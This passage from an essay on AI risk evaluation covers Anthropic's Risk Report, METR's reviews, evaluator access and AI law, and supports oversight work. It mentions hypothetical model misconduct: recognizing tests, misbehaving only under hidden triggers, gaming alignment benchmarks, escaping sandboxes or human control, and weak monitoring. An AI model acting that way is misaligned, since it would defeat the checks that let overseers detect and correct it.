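
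The tolerable rate of catastrophic harm is far below any rate in the cost table, so developers and evaluators argue from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and cites experience with earlier models, training experiments designed to produce bad behavior, tests of the current models, and safeguards such as monitoring. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, or may misbehave only in situations that are hard to find.

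In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

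If a model is unable to carry out an attack, its rate of successful attacks is zero for every prompt, including any hidden trigger that no test would find. Sampling can't show this, but an argument from limited capabilities has to be made again for each more capable model, and the limit is getting harder to measure. In June, METR couldn't establish an upper bound on the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, with its 38 tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

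Evaluators also rely on what happens after release. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use provides more samples than any audit could pay for. A hundred million uses without an incident would rule out a rate above about 1 in 33 million. However, this evidence covers only incidents that someone would notice, exposes the public to the risk while it builds up, and doesn't help with harms that must not happen even once.

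Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing companies' claims about risk is premature. Companies don't state these claims in a standard form that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. This is a fair objection to putting a number on the risk of catastrophe, but developers can still state testable claims about more common steps toward it, such as escapes from a sandbox.

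### Access by agreement and by law

The evaluator's access matters more when there are so many kinds of evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it cannot veto their risk analyses. It can still redact confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

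Anthropic granted this access voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its power to evaluate models itself and to demand access to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the European nor the Californian law sets a maximum rate for any harmful output, so auditors still have to choose one.
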